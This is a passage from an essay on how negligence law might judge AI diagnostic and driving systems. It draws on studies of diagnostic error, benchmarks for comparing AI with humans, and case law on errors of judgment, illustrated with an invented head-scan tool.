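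Ordinary visits account for four-fifths of the estimated errors because there are so many of them, but their 2.1% error rate is based on 13 errors in 614 records. Each of those 13 errors represents more than 700,000 people in the national estimate. Singh and colleagues think the true number is higher, partly because their software could not catch every type of error. They counted only missed opportunities and excluded unusual presentations and appropriate decisions to watch and wait.

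*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many people diagnostic errors seriously harm each year across all care settings. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, it multiplies the yearly number of cases by the share that doctors miss or diagnose late, then by the share of those errors that result in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a miss rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 missed strokes, of which some 94,000 result in death or permanent disability. Extending the estimate to all diseases gives 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. A stricter way of counting cases lowers the total to 549,000. The estimate leaves out harm from false alarms, and Newman-Toker and colleagues do not know how much of the harm better care would have prevented.

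The stroke figure depends heavily on the method. It comes from a review of emergency care, and *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report* recounts that ten emergency medicine organisations disputed the review's data and conclusions. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* used a different method and found a potential earlier error in 9.7% of 122,289 stroke admissions, but 4.0% of patients would have visited an emergency department anyway, which leaves 5.7%. Rates also differ greatly between diseases. In Newman-Toker's figures, doctors miss 1.5% of heart attacks and 62% of spinal abscesses, so pointing out that doctors also make mistakes is not much help without specifying which doctors and which disease.

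A team led by Andrew Auerbach reviewed the records of 2,428 patients who had died or been moved to intensive care at 29 American academic hospitals. In the 2024 study, the team found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of them and judged that such errors contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. These were the sickest patients, and one of Auerbach's co-authors warned in a statement from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not give the overall rate for hospitals. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary admissions to five Swiss hospitals in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* and found errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%. Most of the errors caused some harm, typically a longer stay or an extra procedure, but only five patients died, suffered permanent disability or came close to dying as a result.

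### Which injuries are negligent

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined how often medical injuries involve negligence. Doctors reviewed more than 30,000 records of patients in New York hospitals in 1984. From these, Brennan, Leape and Laird (1991) estimated that medical care had injured 98,609 of the state's 2.67 million hospital patients, and that 27,179 of the injuries, about 28%, involved negligence. Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) found errors in the management of 58% of the injuries, and the reviewers judged slightly more than half of those errors not to be negligent.

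By contrast, the reviewers attributed 75% of the injuries from diagnostic mishaps to negligence. A patient with a missed bleed might well cite that figure, but the reviewers could see the injury in the records, and knowing about a bad outcome can make the earlier care look worse.

Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, matched the records to malpractice claims and found 47. Across the state there were 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim. They add that this ratio overstates how likely a negligently injured patient was to claim, because most of the claims in the sample were for events the reviewers had not classed as negligent injuries. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, counts 51 claims in its critique, *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*. By its count, the reviewers found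 no injury in 26 of them and negligent injury in only nine.

In a 2006 study, David Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 closed malpractice claims from five American insurers. Doctors who read the files found no injury in 3% and no error in 37%. Patients received money in 73% of the claims in which an error had caused injury, and in 28% of those without an error. So the system separates the two groups fairly well once a patient has made a claim, although the reviewers were looking for error, which is easier to establish than negligence. Its main failure is that most patients injured by negligence never make a claim. For the same reason, having faced few lawsuits is very weak evidence that an AI developer built its tool carefully.

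### Disagreement and hindsight

Experts who read the same file often disagree about whether there was an error. In the Swiss study, two trained internists gave the same answer for 299 of 347 patients, or 86%. Agreement was this high because most patients had no error and were easy to classify. Both reviewers independently found an error in only 18 patients. They disagreed about 48 others, and the team eventually decided that 32 of these had an error.

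Researchers correct for easy agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Marx and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43, which implies that chance would have produced about 76% agreement. Another statistic, designed for rare findings, gave a higher value of 0.84. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a review of 2,057 consultations in English general practice, had a kappa of 0.63, higher than in most comparable studies. One expert's opinion that the radiologist should have seen the bleed is therefore weak evidence, even if the expert is honest and well qualified.

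In 1991, Robert Caplan and colleagues tested how hindsight affects judgments of care. They took 21 cases in which patients were harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care, without telling them the purpose of the study. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

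### A fairer review

These findings suggest reviewing the missed bleed in two stages. One group uses the later scans to confirm that the patient was bleeding, since nobody can establish that the tool was wrong without knowing what happened later. A second group, which does not know the outcome, sees the original scan and the symptoms recorded that day, and decides whether the bleed was visible. The organisers should mix the scan with others from the same period, including healthy ones and bleeds that the tool found, because a reviewer who receives a single scan from a law firm can guess that something went wrong.

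Each reviewer should reach a judgment before hearing the others'. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if all three know about the brain damage, because that knowledge biases their judgments in the same direction. Reviewers could use the format from the Swiss study, which had 13 questions answered on a seven-point scale. The last question was whether the doctors had missed an opportunity. A score of five or more meant an error, three or four meant unsure, and senior doctors settled disagreements. But the study's reviewers could see how the patient's illness had developed, so hindsight may have raised their count of errors.

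Reviewers should judge each decision using only the information available when it was made. A radiologist made one decision in a few minutes, while the developer made decisions when it trained the tool, when it released it, and as complaints came in. Reviewers need the test results and complaints the developer had at each of those times, if it kept them. Jurors will know about the injury, but the experts who advise them can review the case without being told about it.

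### Six causes of AI errors

Graber's categories need some adjustment to fit software. The table groups AI errors under six causes, with examples from the head-scan tool.

| Cause | Example | Who could have prevented it | What would show fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence absent from the input | The bleed is too small to appear on the scan | Possibly nobody; the hospital, if it chose a coarse scan setting | Instructions or guidelines that called for a finer scan |
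| Gap in training data | The tool learned from very few small bleeds | The developer | Test results that were poor for small bleeds, or no such tests |
| Changed conditions | The hospital buys a new scanner and the tool's scores shift | The hospital, and the developer if it knew of the change | No check after the change, or ignored complaints |
| Badly chosen threshold | The tool gives the scan a high score, just below the cut-off | Whoever set the threshold | Figures showing that a lower threshold would prevent more harm than it cost |
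| Misleading presentation | The screen shows "no bleeding" when the tool could not read part of the scan | The developer | User tests or complaints showing that radiologists misunderstood the display |
| Use outside the intended purpose | The hospital runs a tool built for adults on infants | The hospital or the radiologist; the developer, if it encouraged the use | Instructions that excluded infants, or marketing that ignored them |

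An investigator can often tell these causes apart by running the tool again, which isn't possible with a radiologist's original judgment. If the tool flags the scan at a lower threshold, the threshold contributed to the miss. If it finds similar bleeds on images from the old scanner but not the new one, the change of scanner is the likely explanation. If it does poorly on small bleeds in images from both scanners, that points to the training data.

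At the invented hospital, the lower threshold would have caught 15 of the 25 missed bleeds. Suppose that reviewers who don't know the outcomes can see no blood on the scans for six of the other ten. Those six are probably no-fault errors, unless a better scan was called for. For the 15, the question is whether catching them would have justified the extra false alarms. The remaining four need further investigation. A 5% miss rate therefore includes both errors that nobody could have prevented and errors that a different setting would have prevented.

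A single miss may have several causes, as in Graber's cases. For example, a small bleed on an image from the new scanner might score just below the threshold, and either a better-trained tool or a check on the scanner might have saved the patient. The developer does not escape liability merely because the hospital could also have prevented the harm.

### Plausible errors

Errors also differ in how easily a person can notice them. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by a team at the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person using the device. The error may be harmless or affect care. Whether an error counts as a hallucination depends on the user, because a patient may believe an answer that a doctor would reject at once.

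Two images in the paper show the difference. One is a CT image with streaks, made by a scanner that could tilt through only a limited range of angles. A radiologist can see the streaks and knows that the scanner caused them. For the other, the researchers reduced a CT scan's resolution fourfold and had an AI model restore the detail. The result looks like a normal scan, but it contains two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient did not have. These errors are evident only when the image is compared with the original. Reducing the resolution had removed information that processing could not recover, and the model filled the gap with patterns it had learned from other people's scans.

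Granstedt and colleagues conclude that an AI device may lead to worse outcomes than a conventional one even if it makes fewer harmful errors. Suppose an older device makes 40 serious errors a year and radiologists catch 90% of them, so four affect patients. A newer one makes only 20, but they are so convincing that radiologists catch only half, so ten affect patients. The paper has no measurements of this kind, and the threshold at which an error becomes plausible is hard to set. But the risk is easy to foresee, so a developer that relies on radiologists to catch its tool's mistakes should have tested whether they catch the kind it makes.

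Language models are prone to plausible errors because they write fluent text whether or not it is true. If a model adds a false diagnosis to a summary of a patient's records, only a doctor who knows the patient well is likely to notice. The mistake may do no harm at first but mislead another doctor months later. This is a reason to treat presentation as a separate cause of error. A tool that marks the doubtful parts of its output may hurt fewer people than one that doesn't, even if it is wrong just as often.

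### Where the comparison with human thinking fails

Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, argues that AI hallucination is structurally parallel to premature closure and confirmation bias, because in each case a confident conclusion rests on incomplete or misleading evidence. Aiersilan therefore favors a single approach to regulating both AI and human errors. The outputs look alike, but a negligence case depends on how the error arose, and in that respect the two are much less similar.

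A doctor who closes a case too early could have reconsidered or asked for another scan. An image-reading tool with fixed settings gives the same output every time it runs on the same scan, as Sánchez notes, so running it again provides no independent check. Some chatbots vary their answers, but several answers from one model may share the same mistake. Sánchez traces the typical errors of algorithms to biased data, shortcuts that models learned in training, and training labels that were poor proxies for what the developer wanted to predict. People made the relevant decisions about data and labels long before the patient arrived.

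The scale of the error also differs. A tired radiologist may miss one bleed and catch a similar one the next morning. The tool may miss every bleed of that type, at every hospital that uses it, until somebody notices, which may take a long time. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning system already in clinical use that scored only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Repetition increases the harm, but it also lowers the cost of prevention per patient, since one correction can protect them all. In Hand's formula, repetition raises P × L, while the developer bears the burden only once.

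It also changes what should count as a no-fault error. Singh and colleagues excluded unusual presentations from their count of missed opportunities, which is fair to a family doctor who may see a rare disease once in a career. But a developer can gather hundreds of examples of that disease from many hospitals before releasing a system. If it had access to those scans and didn't use them, the rarity of the patient's bleed is a poor excuse for missing it.

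## Comparing the system's error rate with human performance

Once reviewers have sorted the 25 missed bleeds by cause, the developer will probably point out that radiologists miss bleeds too. Suppose radiologists working without the tool miss 8% of bleeds and the tool misses 5%. The developer would say that the tool's errors cannot be negligent because it misses fewer bleeds than the people who used to do its job. The patient could answer that some of those radiologists were exhausted at the end of a night shift, or that a rival tool misses only 3%. Each side is proposing a different comparator, meaning the people or systems whose error rate a court compares with the tool's.

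### Average, competent, or twice as good

The average practitioner's performance is the easiest benchmark to measure. But Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, points out that if self-driving cars only have to beat human drivers on average, society accepts some deaths that a human could have avoided. Requiring them to match a perfect driver in every manoeuvre, however, would exclude cars that prevent many more crashes than they cause.

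The average is also a poor match for negligence law. Roughly half of radiologists are worse than average, and the law does not treat them all as negligent. But the average also includes careless readings, and a developer should not be able to use those as an excuse.

Ramakrishnan describes a comparison in which a court measures a diagnostic model's error rate against that of doctors who do comparable work without negligence. This excludes careless readings from the human error rate, but someone has to decide which readings were careless, and expert reviewers may well disagree.

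Another approach requires the system to outperform people by a set margin. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor whose work on self-driving cars Ramakrishnan cites, proposed in 2017 that a manufacturer should satisfy its duty over the design of its driving software if tests before sale show that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Under the same standard, the head-scan tool could miss at most 4% of bleeds, or 20 of 500, so the developer could not claim the protection with 25 misses. The developer would not automatically be negligent, because Geistfeld's threshold only sets when a manufacturer is safe from this kind of claim.

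A margin between the system's error rate and the human rate leaves room for mistakes in the measurements, but requiring that margin before release can lead to avoidable errors. A hospital that relied on radiologists alone until the tool's error rate fell from 5% to 4% would miss 40 bleeds in each year of waiting, when it could have missed 25 by using the tool at 5%.

### The careful and competent driver

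Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them.

A system can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. A vehicle exactly as safe as a careful driver improves safety when it replaces an average driver, but not when it replaces a careful one. Similarly, the head-scan tool might help a small hospital at night but do harm in a specialist centre whose radiologists miss fewer bleeds than it does.

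The benchmark is not yet in operation. The statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it, and until then the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act. The government published a draft in June 2026, and comments close on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers aim to have the secondary legislation in place by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A separate permit for driverless taxis has been available since May 2026, but *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that London's first service did not use it. Wayve supplies the cars to Uber, and they run under private-hire licences, so the law still requires a human on board.

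The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft, explains how ministers chose the standard. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some of them wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted the vehicles could meet this one.

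Ministers regard their "careful and competent" driver standard as higher than the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or impaired. They rejected anything higher mainly because nobody had defined a higher standard that a regulator could measure, and because it would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation and delay the vehicles. "Careful and competent" is also imprecise, but the Dutch vehicle authority defines such a driver more concretely as one skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A hospital could similarly compare its AI tool with radiologists qualified to examine trainees.

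The British draft describes the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and sets no numerical target. Ministers' reasons are that a small fleet produces too few crashes for reliable statistics, crash rates vary between types of road, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and crash figures do not exist when a vehicle first applies for authorisation. These are fair points about cars, but they are much weaker for a tool that reads scans, because its developer can run it on thousands of old scans with known outcomes before any hospital buys it.

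The consultation relies on data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, as evidence that driverless cars can meet a human benchmark. In peer-reviewed research covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Waymo carried out the first study and supplied data for the second. The government cautions that other companies' cars, or cars on British roads, may do less well.

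These figures mostly compare Waymo with drivers in general, while the Act's standard is careful drivers. This may not matter, because the gap between Waymo and the average driver is so large. If careless or impaired people drove 10% of all miles, they would have to account for more than 86% of serious-injury crashes for careful drivers to be as safe as Waymo's cars. The figures can't prove much about fatal crashes, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles and the data cover only 56.7 million.

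The Act governs which vehicles may use the road and leaves negligence claims to the courts. A judge might still find its "careful and competent" standard useful, because it is close to what negligence law already expects of a human driver.

### Pooling people and machines

If an AI system is compared only with people, a poor system could still pass once most systems are better than people. But comparing it only with other systems may be impossible at first, when few exist. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes combining the two comparisons. A court would find an algorithm negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same kind of work.

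The calculation is simple. Say that at present, radiologists working alone read 4,500 bleeds in a region and miss 360, while the tool reads 500 and misses 25. Treating each missed bleed as an injury, the pooled rate is

(360 + 25) / (4,500 + 500) = 77 per 1,000

The tool misses 50 per 1,000, so it passes. Some years later, radiologists alone read only 500 of the region's bleeds and miss 40. Other tools read 4,000 and miss 120, and this tool still reads 500 and misses 25. The pooled rate has fallen to

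(40 + 120 + 25) / (500 + 4,000 + 500) = 37 per 1,000

The tool now fails the standard, although nothing about the tool has changed. Diamantis counts this rising standard as an advantage. The other advantages are that the rule supplies a baseline even when few similar systems exist, and that it encourages firms to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall and no others.

It may seem odd to compare the tool with a pool that includes the tool itself, but this does not affect the result. Call the tool's error rate *t*, everyone else's rate *o*, and the tool's share of the cases *s*. The pooled rate is *st* + (1 − *s*)*o*, so

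*t* − pooled rate = (1 − *s*)(*t* − *o*)

Including the tool in the pooled error rate only moves that rate closer to the tool's own. So as long as someone else handles some of the cases, the tool fails the comparison exactly when its error rate is higher than everyone else's combined rate.

The rule is harder to defend when a developer has ignored an inexpensive improvement. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis answered yes when asked whether a company would escape liability if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone but caused fewer accidents than the baseline. On that view, the head-scan developer would owe nothing today for using the higher threshold, even though Hand's formula plainly required the lower one. A firm with a 3% miss rate could also be careless if it knew how to reach 2% at little cost but did not do so.

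In a mature market the rule may also be too strict. If three tools of equal market share miss 2.9%, 3.0% and 3.1% of bleeds, the rule makes the third negligent, even though no patient would notice the difference. Courts accept that a below-average surgeon meets the standard of care if the operation was competent. For these reasons the pooled rate works better as evidence than as the whole test. An error rate far above it needs an explanation, but even a developer whose tool passes may have omitted a precaution that any sensible developer would have taken.

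### When the AI becomes the standard

In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) proposes that courts at first compare a computer's act with that of a reasonable person, provided the supplier can show that the computer is safer than a reasonable person. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use, courts would judge people, too, by what a "reasonable computer" would have done.

Abbott's argument starts from *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which the court refused to lower the standard of care for a defendant of below-average intelligence. A driver with slow reflexes is likewise liable for a crash that an ordinary driver would have avoided. Abbott reasons that when most cars drive themselves better than people can, even a good human driver will be in the same position as the driver with slow reflexes, and should be liable for the accidents that result.

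A driver is going 40 miles an hour on a dry road when a child runs out 150 feet ahead. If the same model of car would stop in about 100 feet under automated control, a human driver who hits the child is liable under this test, even if no human could have stopped in time. Abbott thinks this test is easier to apply than the usual one, which relies on a fictional reasonable person, because a jury can find out what the software would have done.

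A court would not apply the computer standard if no suitable system existed, if the defendant could not get one, if it was prohibitively expensive, or if there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation that required one. People could also still drive for pleasure if they accepted the cost of their accidents, though Abbott expects insurance prices to discourage most people from doing so.

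Abbott prefers this test to asking whether a reasonable person would have used the machine at all. In Abbott's example, a self-driving car is ten times safer than people in general but only half as safe on ice. A human driver hits black ice and crashes, although she drove as well as anyone could. She was negligent to drive herself if the court considers only whether self-driving cars are generally safer, but not if it considers what the car would have done on that ice, because the car would probably have crashed too. Similarly, a head-scan tool may be more accurate than radiologists overall but less accurate on patients who have just had brain surgery, so a court needs the error rate for the kind of case in dispute.

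Once the standard applied to AI systems themselves, a court would have to decide whether to compare a system with the industry's customary, average or safest technology. Abbott leaves the choice open. If only the safest tool is good enough, every other developer is negligent, even one whose tool misses just one more bleed per thousand. If the customary tool is good enough, a dominant company can set its own standard. A reasonable middle course would ask whether the safer method was available and affordable when the developer released its tool, so the court would again be considering the cost of precautions.

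### Making the comparison fair

All these proposals depend on error rates, and a developer can make its rate look better by choosing easy cases. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, consider "safer than a human driver" a superficial test, partly because it is hard to build a human baseline from truly comparable driving. The head-scan figures could hide this problem. Perhaps the hospitals with the tool see mostly large bleeds, while the radiologists working alone see many more small ones:

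| | Radiologists alone | The tool |
|---|---|---|
| Large bleeds missed | 60 of 3,000 (2%) | 14 of 450 (3.1%) |
| Small bleeds missed | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 11 of 50 (22%) |
| All bleeds missed | 360 of 4,500 (8%) | 25 of 500 (5%) |

The tool misses a higher share of both large and small bleeds than the radiologists do, but its overall miss rate is lower because it received fewer small ones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. With the radiologists' mix of cases, the tool would miss about 9.4%. A fair comparison either adjusts for the mix of cases or tests the tool and the radiologists on the same patients.

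Random assignment is the most reliable way to ensure that two methods are compared on similar cases. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other, an AI system scored the images, and radiologists read low-risk ones once and high-risk ones twice, using the system's marks as a guide. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The AI group had almost the same rate of false alarms and required 44% fewer readings.

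Finding more cancers does not show how many each method missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with pairs of radiologists who did not, so it provides good evidence for AI-supported reading but little evidence about AI reading alone.

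The comparison should also reflect real working conditions. Radiologists in a laboratory study may lack the patient's notes, and tests on clean archived images leave out the blurred scans a tool would receive in an emergency department. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested an assistant in ordinary use at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The assistant, built on an OpenAI model, checked clinicians' records during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The study compared clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

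OpenAI took part in that study. The reviewers worked from written records, so the assistant may have improved the notes as well as the care. Patients' own reports showed no clear difference in recovery. But the study measured whether busy clinicians acted on the assistant's warnings, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

The comparison also has to weight errors by the harm they do. For cars, the Changing Lanes newsletter article *Ten Times Safer* lists measures that range from any collision to deaths alone, and a vehicle might pass one and fail another. For head scans, missed bleeds have to be weighed against false alarms. Suppose that radiologists raise false alarms on 3% of healthy scans. In 10,000 scans with 500 bleeds, they miss 40 bleeds and raise 285 false alarms, while the tool misses 25 and raises 950. The tool does less harm only if one missed bleed is worse than about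 44 false alarms. Most people would accept that weighting for bleeding in the brain, but perhaps not for a harmless cyst.

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical advice from language models, focuses on the severity of errors. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for help, with specialist ratings of how helpful or harmful each possible action would be. The worst of the 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases. The best were safer than the generalist doctors who answered the same cases. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test, so a reviewer who checked only whether the model's statements were true would have missed most of them.

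A lower overall error rate can hide harm to one group of patients. Koopman and Widen warn that a technology may lower total risk while moving some of it onto other people, and the British draft says that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Of 500 bleeds, the head-scan tool might miss 25 and radiologists 40. But if 100 of those bleeds were in patients over 80, the tool might miss 13 of them and radiologists only eight, so the older patients would be worse off with the tool. The developer should report results by age, sex and ethnicity, and the hospital should consider having radiologists read older patients' scans first.

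All of these rates are uncertain because they are based on small numbers of cases. With 25 misses in 500 bleeds, the tool's long-run miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.4% to 7.3% (the 95% confidence interval). In the earlier pooling calculation, the whole interval is below the pooled rate of 7.7%, so the tool passes. In the later one, the interval includes the pooled rate of 3.7%. A tool with a true miss rate of 3.7% would still miss 25 or more bleeds in about one year out of 12 by chance.

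A court need not insist on 95% confidence, which is a convention among scientists. Civil plaintiffs usually have to prove only that their case is more likely true than not, and on these figures the tool is probably worse than the pool. Data from other hospitals could also narrow the interval. If ten hospitals of the same size used the tool and it missed 5% of their bleeds, the interval would be 4.4% to 5.6%, and bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation. The developer is best placed to collect those figures, so it should not benefit when a case rests on one hospital's numbers.

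### What happens when everyone uses the tool

Ramakrishnan has two objections to defining an AI system's negligence by a statistical baseline. The first is that the comparison becomes circular. If nearly all competent doctors rely on the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate will be nearly the same as the model's. When the model gives a patient a wrong diagnosis and a court compares the two rates, even a poor model can hardly fail the comparison.

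Diamantis's pooling partly answers this objection. In the later head-scan calculation, other tools read 4,000 of the 5,000 bleeds, providing a comparison independent of this tool. This fails if one tool dominates. When every radiologist follows the same tool, *o* in the earlier equation equals *t*, and the difference is zero whatever the tool's error rate. Rival tools may not help much either if they share an underlying model, because they may miss the same bleeds.

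Hospitals could measure radiologists' error rate independently by having them read a random sample of scans before they see the tool's output. This would take some time, and the sample would need to be large, since only one scan in 20 shows a bleed. Radiologists who seldom read alone may also become less skilled, which would make the tool look better than it is. An error rate recorded before hospitals adopted the tool avoids that problem, but it stays fixed while medicine improves. Hospitals that used both measures could at least tell whether the tool is getting better or the radiologists are getting worse.

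Ramakrishnan's other objection is that general-purpose models often have no natural comparator. One example is an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions so badly that the house burns down. Few households employ a person to do that job, so there is no human error rate to use. Comparing the assistant with other AI systems would require deciding whether to include only models with the same architecture or the same computing power, and whether to compare models or the complete products that other companies have built around them.

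Pooling avoids some of these questions because Diamantis groups actors by what they do, and a system's architecture makes no difference to the person it harms. But a court must still describe the activity, and the description can decide the case. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to take a painkiller and rest. A court could compare it with emergency doctors, with nurses on a telephone helpline, or with what people find when they search the internet. The chatbot might do worse than the doctors and better than the search results, and the pooled rate would depend on how many of each the court included. The cases would also be hard to count, since nobody knows how many of the chatbot's users had a brain bleed.

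A court could sensibly start with how the developer promoted the product. If the developer advertised the chatbot as a source of medical advice, it is fair to compare the chatbot's error rate with the helpline nurse's. If the developer offered it for help with everyday writing, there may be no fair error rate for judging its medical advice, and the court would do better to ask which precautions the developer should have taken for users who asked about their health anyway.

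Both objections are to defining a model's negligence by its error rate. They are weaker if the court judges the developer's decision to release the tool, as Ramakrishnan recommends, because the error rate is then one piece of evidence among several. A developer that knew its tool missed more bleeds than unaided radiologists, and sold it as a replacement for them, would struggle to show that the release was reasonable. A developer whose tool had a much lower error rate would have a good argument that the release was reasonable, though it may still be at fault for a particular error it could easily have prevented.

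## Judging a single error by a system with a good record

Suppose that three of the tool's 25 misses were bleeds so large that any attentive radiologist would have seen them. They are among the four misses that the lower threshold would not have prevented and the reviewers could not yet explain. Radiologists working alone would have missed 40 bleeds that year, but not these three.

The tool's lower miss rate helps the developer defend its decision to sell the tool, but these three patients need only argue that the developer should have sold a version that also recognised their kind of bleed. If the developer could easily have done so, the tool could have missed 22 bleeds instead of 25, and radiologists' 40 misses do not justify the other three. The same problem arises in malpractice law when a surgeon with an excellent record makes one bad mistake.

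### Errors of judgment

English judges sometimes excuse a mistake as a mere "error of judgment". Gregson (2025), in *Errors of Judgment and the Reasonable Person*, argues that they use the phrase to recognise that even a reasonable person is only human. The best-known medical case is *Whitehouse v Jordan* (1981). A doctor pulled repeatedly and forcefully on a baby's head with forceps, and the baby was born with brain damage. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that a professional's error of judgment is not negligent. He proposed asking a competent and careful practitioner whether the same thing could have happened to them while doing their best. The House of Lords also found for the doctor but rejected Denning's general statement. Lord Fraser said that an error of judgment "may, or may not, be negligent", depending on whether a reasonable professional would have made it.

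Most of the people whom judges excuse had to act quickly. Gregson describes a police driver who, while chasing a suspected stolen car at night, skidded on gravel and seriously injured a suspect. The driver could have braked earlier with almost no disadvantage, so he would have been negligent under a strict cost-benefit test, but the court did not find him negligent. Others had to make a difficult estimate, such as an auction valuer who priced two paintings at £30 to £50. The paintings later sold for more than £88,000 after someone suggested that George Stubbs had painted them, but the valuer was not negligent either. Without this allowance for human weakness, Gregson writes, the law would measure people against the best possible conduct, or against what a computer would have done.

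This reasoning does little to help developers. Software does not panic or tire, and its developers had months to decide what to test. The valuer's case is the closest to theirs, because choosing a threshold or a mix of training scans also involves predictions that nobody can make exactly. But even doctors seldom benefit from the allowance. Gregson found few medical cases in which a court expressly excused a mistake.

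American judges have disagreed about whether jurors should hear about errors of judgment at all. In *Ouellette by Ouellette v. Subak* (1986), the Supreme Court of Minnesota considered a claim against two family doctors who had let an apparently overdue pregnancy continue because their examinations suggested that the due date was wrong. The child had severe brain damage, and a jury awarded $1 million. The trial judge had refused to give the jurors a standard instruction that excuses an "honest error in judgment" when a doctor picks one accepted treatment over another. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because it thought the jurors should have heard some caution about judging a decision made on conflicting evidence. But it dropped the word "honest", which draws attention to the doctor's good faith instead of their care. Under its new wording, a doctor may choose an accepted treatment that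 later fails if the choice was acceptable on the information available and the doctor took reasonable care to obtain that information. The court contrasted such choices with a lack of skill, such as when a surgeon's knife slips, which it considered a straightforward basis for a malpractice claim.

The Hawaii Supreme Court went further in *Hirahara v. Tanaka* (1998). Hirahara was lying with his head low for a routine operation when the anaesthetist mistakenly injected an anaesthetic heavier than spinal fluid, which flowed towards his brain. An alarm sounded twice because his blood was short of oxygen, and the second time he did not respond. The surgeon asked whether he should stop, said he needed only a couple more minutes, and finished. Hirahara's heart had stopped, and he never regained consciousness. The trial judge told the jury that a doctor is not necessarily negligent for an error in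 judgment, and the jury found that the surgeon was not negligent. The Supreme Court set the verdict aside and disapproved the phrase "error in judgment" altogether, citing nine decisions from other states. It objected that jurors cannot tell whether "error" means a choice that was wrong when the doctor made it or one that looks wrong only in hindsight. Judges in Hawaii may still tell jurors that a bad result alone is not negligence.

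Missing the three large bleeds is more like the slipped knife than the disputed pregnancy, because no school of radiology considers it acceptable to miss a large bleed. However, the developer's choice of which mix of scans to train the tool on could be a reasonable judgment of the kind the Minnesota court had in mind only if the developer had taken care to find out how the tool performed on each type of bleed.

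### Lapses that nobody can always avoid

Since 1988, Mark Grady, a law professor at UCLA, has developed a theory of why courts are so strict about slips. It distinguishes durable precautions, such as a fence bought once, from nondurable ones, such as the blind-spot check a driver must repeat at every lane change. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) uses the example of counting surgical sponges. A surgeon who never counts them has a bad plan, and a court can condemn it by comparing the burden of counting with the harm it would prevent. A surgeon who always counts but once gets the number wrong has a good plan and has made what Grady calls a compliance error.

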